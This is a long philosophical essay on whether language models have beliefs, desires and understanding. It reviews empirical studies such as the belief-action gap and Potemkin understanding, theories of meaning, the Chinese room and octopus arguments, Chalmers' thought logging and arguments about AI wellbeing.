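Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs inside the model rather than in its responses. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved around a nine-by-nine grid written as text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, its input showed the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key.

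Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate from the model's activations where it took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated how much the model valued each position by finding values that would best explain its moves. They then defined the belief-action gap as

expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

where both expected values depend on the beliefs read from its activations.

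Suppose the activations indicate an 80 per cent chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20 per cent chance that it is in cell B. Moving right is worth 10 from A and nothing from B, while moving up is worth 4 from either, so the expected values are 8 for right and 4 for up. The gap between the best expected value and that of the chosen move is 4 if the agent moves up and zero if it moves right, even if it is actually in B. The gap measures how well the move fits the belief, whether or not the belief is true.

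Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer immediately. The gaps in the table are averages over 3,194 decisions, and the percentages are for positions they had not used to fit the probes or values.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe finds the exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
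| Probe is at most one step out | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Inferred values predict the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better, although probes identified its location from its activations less accurately. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning did not improve the moves simply by giving the model a clearer representation of its location. That seems right, but the probes' lower accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost track of its location. The probes used activations from only the last three tokens before the move, and the model could still refer to the grid in the prompt.

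The values are a weaker part of the measurement. With four possible moves, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so values that predict 29.2 per cent of moves are weak evidence of what the model was trying to do. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, each time to the same kind of move they were assessing. The gap may therefore have fallen partly because one set of values fitted its moves better than the other.

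Other results do not depend on the inferred values. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned, along with six reports about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one report switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. All six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one. So the model's preferred move often changed without any apparent change in what it took the facts to be.

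Finally, Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's moves. When they added a sentence to its reasoning recommending its second choice, the model often switched to that move. It always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 per cent, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 95 per cent or more. Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

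These edits targeted the model's choice of move, not its apparent belief about its location. The Othello experiments instead changed the represented board and checked whether the moves fitted the new one. The weak results of these edits therefore don't show that the model's moves were independent of what its activations represented about the grid, and Okcu and colleagues don't claim that they do.

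### Models that can define a concept but misapply it

In an earlier study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply concepts that they can explain. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

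Mancoridis and colleagues gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had done so, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one. (The published error rate for classification is 0.55 because the study doubles it, so that 1 means no better than guessing.)

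The argument depends on how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define "haiku" wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues infer that a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person has understood a concept, but not whether a model has. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The critic also complained that the study did not give the tasks to people. That is a serious omission, although the critic doubts that people who knew the definitions would fail as often as the models did.

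The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. The models applied the rule to a new grid correctly in 63 to 89 per cent of puzzles. Beger and colleagues also asked them to write the rule as a program, recognise examples of it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models passed all five of these tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of a set of 50 new puzzles. Part of the drop comes from having to pass five tests instead of one, and most of the models were using little reasoning.

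Sometimes a model got one of the other tasks wrong even though its program passed the puzzle's own examples. The program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21.1 per cent of these cases. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. A low figure is to be expected, since a fully correct program can never agree with a wrong answer. Still, about a fifth of the errors seem to have come from consistently following a different rule that also fitted the examples, and the rest from going against the model's own rule.

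Newer models can also be unreliable about definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found that most of the five models they tested, including GPT-5.2, rejected many correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often accepted a definition despite noticing a problem with it.

### How the results fit together

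These findings are compatible, partly because the models differ. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence increases with capability, so we should expect more of it from their best models than from gpt-oss-20b. Yamin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the probabilities that models reported with the diagnoses the models chose. Knowing a model's diagnosis as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15 per cent on average for Llama-4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. If the reported probability had included all the model's information about the patient, knowing the diagnosis would not have improved the prediction.

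The tasks also differ. Whether to screen a patient depends mostly on one probability, whereas choosing a good move in a maze also requires planning a route. A model might know where it is and where the walls are but plan badly, so a bad move would not show that its beliefs were wrong.

The studies also measure different things. Smolin and Wilder mainly test whether a model's responses rise and fall together, and each question can have its own threshold. Suppose a bet is worth taking whenever the chance of disease is above 33 per cent, but a model refuses it until the chance it reports reaches 70 per cent. Its choices are predictable but don't fit its reports and instructions. Some weaker models behaved roughly like this, and were often more reluctant to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision about screening. The belief-action gap, by contrast, counts every move that falls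 short of the best one.

In some cases, a model might seem to know something but not act on it because its threshold for acting is high. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B could distinguish hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The model may not have used the information at all, or it may have needed to be nearly certain before flagging a hazard. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to check whether the model flagged hazards more often when the probe's signal was stronger.

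A model can have a small gap between what it mentions and what it chooses, and still choose badly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models deciding on cancer treatment mentioned the correct next step but did not choose it in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases. The most cautious models had the largest gaps because they often asked for more information instead of choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

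It also matters whether the questions are asked in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Within a conversation, a model can make new answers fit its earlier ones, so coherence across separate conversations is better evidence of a lasting belief. A model's incoherence across conversations is weaker evidence against a belief it holds during only one of them.

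### What incoherence shows

When a model's responses conflict, it may have no belief on the matter, a different belief from the one we expected, or a belief that it acts on badly. On an action-based account, we should expect a different pattern in the rest of its behaviour in each case.

If the model has no belief, knowing some of its responses should not help to predict the others. This seems nearly true of the weakest models on some of Smolin and Wilder's questions, although even their choices usually rose somewhat with z. If the model has a different belief, its errors should be consistent with each other, as they are for someone who has miscounted the syllables in a haiku. In the grid puzzles, for example, some errors matched the models' own programs. If the model has a belief but acts on it badly, most of its responses should fit the belief, and the exceptions should become rarer when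 it has more time to think or a simpler choice to make.

The model that walked into walls seems to be a case of the third kind. It could say which way was blocked, and it is hard to think of a goal that hitting a wall would serve. But there were only three such cases, and the model was asked about the walls separately from making its moves. Asking might have led it to work out something it had not worked out when it moved. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models correctly judged that a source was lying but often failed to use that judgement when choosing between two options. A similar doubt applies here, because the judgement and the choice came from separate prompts.

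To say that an agent failed to act on a belief, we also need some other reason to think it has that belief. On an action-based account, that reason has to come from the agent's other responses, so the explanation makes sense only if the agent is coherent most of the time. Otherwise we could defend any claim about what an agent believes by blaming conflicting responses on poor execution.

Smolin and Wilder point out that people also let the wording of a problem sway them, act against what they say they believe, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability theory. Nora might tell Ben that her flask is full and then stop at the stream out of habit. We would not conclude that she has no belief about the flask, because the rest of what she says and does that day fits the belief that it is full. It would be unfair to demand more coherence from a model than from a person.

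The comparison does not show how coherent the models are by human standards, though, because Smolin and Wilder did not put their 16 questions to people, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not ask people to apply the concepts they had defined. Tests on people would also have to account for memory. As Yamin and colleagues note, asking people what they believe can change what they do next, whereas researchers can put each question to a model in a fresh conversation. Someone who remembers saying that a patient probably has kidney disease may recommend screening partly to be consistent, so people might look more coherent than models even if their beliefs were no steadier.

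## What action-based accounts imply about understanding in AI

Consistent answers are some evidence that a language model has beliefs, but they do not settle whether it means or understands what it writes. Suppose Nora asks a model whether she can drink from a stream, and it replies "Boil the water first." We can ask whether those words mean anything, whether the model means them as Ben would if he gave her the same advice, and whether it understands them. The answers can differ even for a person. If Nora knows no French and reads aloud a random sentence from a French phrasebook, the sentence has a meaning, but she doesn't understand it and isn't telling anyone anything. Goldstein and Levinstein use a similar case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to separate what a speaker's words mean from whether the speaker has a mind.

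### Whether the words mean anything

Millikan holds that a word persists for much the same reason as a beaver's tail slap does, which is that using it tends to benefit both speaker and hearer. The function of a plain statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief. Grindrod (2024) applies this theory to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. On this view, an uttered word gets its meaning from the history of its use, so the speaker need not have any particular thought in mind. An ant whose trail happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned" has not used the sentence, because the function of those words does not help explain the trail. A language model, by contrast, has learned when people use "boil", and Grindrod argues that its output therefore depends partly on what they use the word for.

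Grindrod does not extend this to a program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before, since such a program would probably not capture why people use the words they do. But the difference between that program and a language model seems to be one of degree, and a photocopier's copies are meaningful even though it captures nothing about why people use words. If words can get their meaning this easily, we can infer little about whether a model means its words from the fact that they have meaning.

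Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words don't mean anything. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they say her intention settles which. If she meant the animal, she has said something false, even if everyone else can see a cricket bat there. They add that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so only an intention can connect it with one of them. In their view, language models have no such intentions, so their outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced them.

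These intentions need not be deliberate. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought that an animal is stuck there explains why she speaks. This is close to an action-based account, so their case against language models depends on how the models work. They say that a model splits text into fragments that may have no meaning, and encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also say that it learns only to predict these fragments, and selects from the likely ones partly at random.

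The claim about "bat" is true only of a model's first step. Grindrod explains that older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, but current models revise the list based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which activated features for a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it. The model also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. States like these are at least candidates for the inner causes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

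People who deny that the model's states have content could reply that its lists of numbers can be interpreted in many ways. But so can the firing of Sita's neurons, and they take for granted that her concepts are about animals or sports equipment. They need a theory that gives content to her brain states and not to the model's. They also argue that a model would have learned the same weights from a language with the same patterns of words but different meanings. If so, what the model's words mean depends on something outside it. Most philosophers accept that what Nora and her twin mean by "water" also depends on something outside them.

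The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen think that other people's use of words supplies this outside connection. In an example based on theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. A model that has learned the name from people's writing might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when they call the pet by that name. This shows that a word's history does not by itself determine what the word refers to when someone starts a new use. It is less clear that continuing the old use requires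 any intention beyond using the name in the ordinary way.

### What each theory requires

Whether a model means or understands its words depends largely on what happens inside it and what it can do. The main theories have different requirements, and an agent that can use tools or control a body usually comes closer to meeting them than a model that handles only text.

| | Requirement | Text-only model | Agent with tools or a body |
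|---|---|---|---|
| Success semantics | States that combine with desires to cause actions | Doubtful, as it is unclear what the model wants | Plausible, if the agent has goals |
| Teleosemantics | States with functions that involve the world | Disputed, as training rewards predicting text | Plausible, if training rewarded results in the world |
| Inferential role (causal) | Links between perceptions, thoughts and actions | Partly met, mainly between thoughts | More fully met |
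| Inferential role (Brandom) | Commitments that others can hold the speaker to | Disputed | Disputed for the same reason |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires best explain | Partly met, but unstable | Often met within a single task |

Success semantics is easiest to apply to an agent that does something other than talk. Suppose an inner state leads a coding agent to change line 40 of a program to stop it crashing, and also to advise a colleague to check that line. Both actions succeed if the fault is in line 40. The theorist can therefore compare these actions, as in the bakery example, but the theory also needs the agent to have a desire. On Whyte's definition, a desire is for the outcome that ends the desire and reinforces the action it caused. Training reinforces an agent's actions, but it has usually finished before anyone gives the agent this program to fix. A defender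 could say that the agent acquired a general desire to complete tasks, from which more specific desires follow. For a model trained only on text, training reinforced correct predictions, so the model's states may be about which words come next.

Teleosemantics raises the same doubt. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that predicting missing words concerns only relations between words, so training a model to do it would not give the model's inner states the function of representing the world. Grindrod agrees with this argument, though Butlin has since modified it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, such as the text of a physics book. This is a good reply because natural selection also favours frogs only for leaving offspring, yet their visual states can still be about flies or food. But if most people misquote a line from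 a film, a network trained only to predict text does best by expecting the misquotation. In cases like this, its states track what people write rather than what is true.

Later training can change this. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model may acquire functions that involve the world, for example when people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod objects that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict text, so it would be odd if a relatively minor procedure determined whether its states have meaning. A teleosemanticist need not find this odd, because on their account a state's meaning depends on what training selected it to do, and a small amount of learning can give a new use to an ability that took much longer to develop.

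The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important parts of meaning, because much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. They thought nobody can tell from a model's training data or objective whether it has such concepts, so we have to examine how its internal states are related. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After seeing examples of some directions on a grid, it could name others not in the examples, and it could match colour words to numerical colour values in a similar way. This suggests that it had learned how the concepts are related.

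Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations does not determine a meaning. An AND gate, an electrical component whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, has the same pattern as the inferences for "and", but it may be part of a lighting panel and represent nothing. They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already say something true or false. This is a strong objection to defining "and" by the pattern alone. But Harman's definition concerned thoughts that someone accepts or rejects, and a gate does neither, so the dispute is about whether anything a model does counts as accepting a thought. For words such as "water", relations between concepts also fail to determine what the word refers to, as the Twin Earth thought experiment showed. Block would add a connection to water itself, which for a text-only model has to run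 through what people have written.

### Whether a model can make a commitment

Brandom holds that meaning something involves undertaking commitments. Philosophers who apply his ideas to language models disagree about what they imply about the models. Arai and Tsugawa think the theory suits the models. They find a normative element in training that uses people's ratings, which adjusts a model towards what people count as a good answer.

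Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when people talk with a model, the people supply all the norms. When a model gives Nora bad advice about the stream, she and others decide that it was wrong, and only people can be held to account for it. On this view, speakers can undertake commitments only if they belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction them, and only if they bear the consequences of losing others' trust. Because this test concerns a speaker's standing, no behaviour could show that a model passes it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems that standing.

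A model can take back a claim when Nora challenges it, and its developers may retrain it after complaints. Fenoglio can answer that people also repair a faulty thermometer without holding it responsible. But if commitment depends on how a community treats a speaker, a model could gain or lose commitment without changing. This is plausible for promises and testimony, where responsibility matters, but seems less plausible as a test of whether a model understands that boiling kills germs.

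### Acting from beliefs and desires

Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires best explain what a system does, so they do not need to settle what training selected for or who is responsible. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why acting only through text should rule out beliefs and desires, since a person who did nothing but type could still have them. Some models also control robots. PaLM-E, for example, could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up when asked. Coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what they want and what they believe about the code.

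Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless consider it an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They are much more confident that the models have internal representations, partly because interventions such as the Othello experiments change what the models do. They worry mainly that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They also note that an agent's goals come from its user, that it often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that several kinds of training and instruction influence its behaviour in conflicting ways.

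It seems an agent can want something even if the goal came from someone else. Ben may fill Nora's flask only because she asked him to, but he still wants to fill it. A short memory doesn't prevent an agent from having beliefs while it works. The mixture of influences is a bigger problem, because an interpretationist needs one set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of the agent's behaviour. If each new wording of a prompt requires a different set, attributing beliefs to the agent explains very little.

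### The lookup table, the Chinese room and the octopus

In 1981, Block described a machine that would behave stably and sensibly by looking up its replies. Programmers would store in a table every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone typed a remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with all the lines so far and print the next line. The table would be too large to exist physically, but Block argued that a machine could converse perfectly in this way without any intelligence.

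This is an objection to theories that consider only behaviour, such as the instrumentalist version of Dennett's view. It doesn't count against Block's own theory, since the table has no thoughts that combine to produce new ones. Nor does it show that language models are unintelligent, because they do not work like the table. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock face. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised. But they also mention evidence that the Othello network uses thousands of narrow rules to choose moves, an approach somewhere between a lookup table and a general method.

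The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts with current language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better conversation may only make the illusion stronger. This objection holds only if a mind requires something besides the right behaviour, so it will not persuade a strict interpretationist. Anyone who accepts Block's example has to look inside the system to find out whether the impression is correct.

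Searle's Chinese room is a more general objection, because it also applies to theories based on what happens inside the system. The man in the room could be following any program, including one whose states have all the inferential roles of a Chinese speaker's thoughts. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the program and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

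An action-based theorist can say that one body would then have two sets of beliefs. The man would answer English questions about the weather from what he has seen, while his Chinese answers would come from the program. The theorist can also point out that the original room only exchanges messages and has no state that leads anyone to drink when there is water nearby. For success semantics and teleosemantics, putting the program in charge of a robot could affect what the program's states mean. Searle thought that a robot's cameras would only supply more symbols. As Grindrod notes, he was asking about understanding rather than meaning, so he could accept that the robot's symbols are connected with water and still deny that the robot understands them.

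The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller made a different objection in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. Its replies work for small talk, but when the other person invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus cannot connect the new words with anything on land. Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

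Their argument applies to inferential roles as well as behaviour, if the system learned those roles only from text. It does not apply to an agent that also learns by seeing and acting. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but reply that a sufficiently capable system could form hypotheses about what produces the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite experiments in which networks learned to predict the output of a hidden process, and the networks' inner states came to match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the hidden states of that process. This is good evidence that a system can learn the structure behind text from the text alone. But two processes made of different things could produce the same output, so knowing their structure would not tell the octopus that there are islands or coconuts. To know that, it needs some further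 connection with islands and coconuts, such as the one Lucy has with Peano.

### What would have the belief

Even if these objections fail and an AI system does have beliefs, it is unclear what exactly would have them. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can continue an astronomer's lecture or a flat-earther's blog. Its behaviour as a whole favours neither view of the Earth's shape. Further training turns such a model into a chatbot that usually writes as a single character, or persona. Many instances of the chatbot run at once, each in its own conversation.

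Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to deal with a model behaving differently across conversations. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The other is to look for a stable goal behind all the sessions, such as pleasing the user. The model might then have constant beliefs but sometimes say things it does not believe. The second suggestion is hard to test, because almost any reply could be an attempt to please the user.

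Even a single instance may have fewer beliefs than it appears to have. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed a chatbot that says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. It answers each question consistently and then names the object. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Before the reply, its dispositions did not favour one object strongly enough for us to say which one it had in mind. The case would be different if it had written down a choice at the start and kept to it.

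The theories also favour different answers about what would have an AI's beliefs. An interpretationist has most reason to attribute them to an instance, or to a persona if many instances behave alike. For a teleosemanticist, the relevant functions come from training, which shaped the weights that all the instances share. An instance's states could still inherit those functions, as a chameleon's new colour does in Millikan's example. Goldstein and Levinstein compare information in the weights to the beliefs a person keeps while asleep, and the activations to what she is thinking now. But a person's stored beliefs and current thoughts belong to the same agent, whereas thousands of instances share one set of weights and may contradict each other.

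A coding agent's persona may change real files. If those changes fit what the persona claims to believe, an action-based theorist has some reason to treat its beliefs as more than fiction, unlike Hamlet's, which affect only what happens in the play.

### Keeping a log of an AI system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", a research goal that depends on many of these questions. A thought logging system would take a full description of how an AI system works, and perhaps of its surroundings, and list the AI's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as beliefs, desires and intentions about something that could be the case. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and therefore aims to make that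 move.

Chalmers thinks a log of an AI system's thoughts would help make AI systems safe. If researchers find only that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are active, they can't tell whether it is representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. They also need to know whether the system expects a harmful outcome or wants it. A complete log would be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the thoughts that are active or most important.

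The proposal is a version of Lewis's problem about Karl, with the advantage that researchers can know nearly everything about a program's inner workings. But those facts do not include what the program's representations mean, so researchers need a theory of content to get from numbers in a network to a log entry such as "the key is in the chest". For the language model's representation of surprise, for example, they would have to choose between the content suggested by its causes and the content suggested by its effects. If Molly were a machine, they would also have to decide whether to record that she gave rain a probability of 0.2 or 0.8.

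According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Information explains the content of perception well but explains abstract concepts such as democracy less well, while the way a system uses a state is often compatible with several contents. Current methods for studying AI models have similar limits. In one study that relied on use, researchers altered a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not write "the Eiffel Tower". An inferential role theorist would say that the altered state had only part of the role of a belief that the tower is in Rome.

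Chalmers avoids some disputes by allowing generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat might represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. This makes his project more practical, but we could not tell from a log of such attitudes alone whether the system understands anything.

### From desires to wellbeing

Some philosophers draw moral conclusions from the idea that AI systems have desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, plans and goals as English sentences. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the other residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions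 in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to most theories of desire, this agent wanted to hold a party. It was disposed to bring the party about, and its conversations that day would be hard to explain if it didn't want one. It also had an inner sentence that stated the goal and guided its behaviour, which is roughly what Fodor required. This last point needs care because the maze experiments showed that a model may not use a line of text in its ordinary sense, but this agent's behaviour did fit the sentence's English meaning.

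Moving from desires to wellbeing requires a theory of what makes a life go well. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that one's desires are fulfilled, so a successful party would be good for the agent that wanted it. Another theory lists things that are good for anyone who has them, such as knowledge and achievement. On that theory, a language agent called Voyager might benefit from steadily acquiring skills in the game Minecraft. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter for wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents probably lack pleasure if it is a distinctive kind of feeling. But some hedonists explain pleasure in terms of desire, and on their view the agents might have it, perhaps after small changes to their design.

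The argument also depends on the desires being of a kind that contributes to wellbeing. Chris Heathwood, who thinks wellbeing depends on desires, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely attractive, and holds that only the second contributes to wellbeing. This is a problem because action-based accounts define desire largely by what it disposes an agent to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that genuine attraction may consist in reasoning normally towards one's basic goals, as opposed to acting from compulsion or habit. On that reading, the party planner is genuinely attracted to its goals, but someone who thinks attraction is a feeling will reject the reading.

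Many people will object that nothing can have wellbeing unless it is conscious. They may be denying that the agents have beliefs and desires at all. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, thinks that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an unconscious system would be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens visited Earth, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

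A critic can also accept that the agent wants a party but deny that it would be worse off if nobody came, because it would not feel disappointed. The example of the aliens doesn't answer this objection, since it shows only how we might attribute beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing does not require consciousness, but an action-based account does little to support this step. We can use it to work out which outcome would fulfil the agent's desire, but not whether that outcome would be good for the agent. On some of the theories they rely on, much simpler programs that learn from rewards also have beliefs and desires. If such desires were enough for wellbeing, those programs would have it too, which a critic could take as a reason to reject the argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, but they think the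 uncertainty is reason enough to reconsider how people treat such systems.
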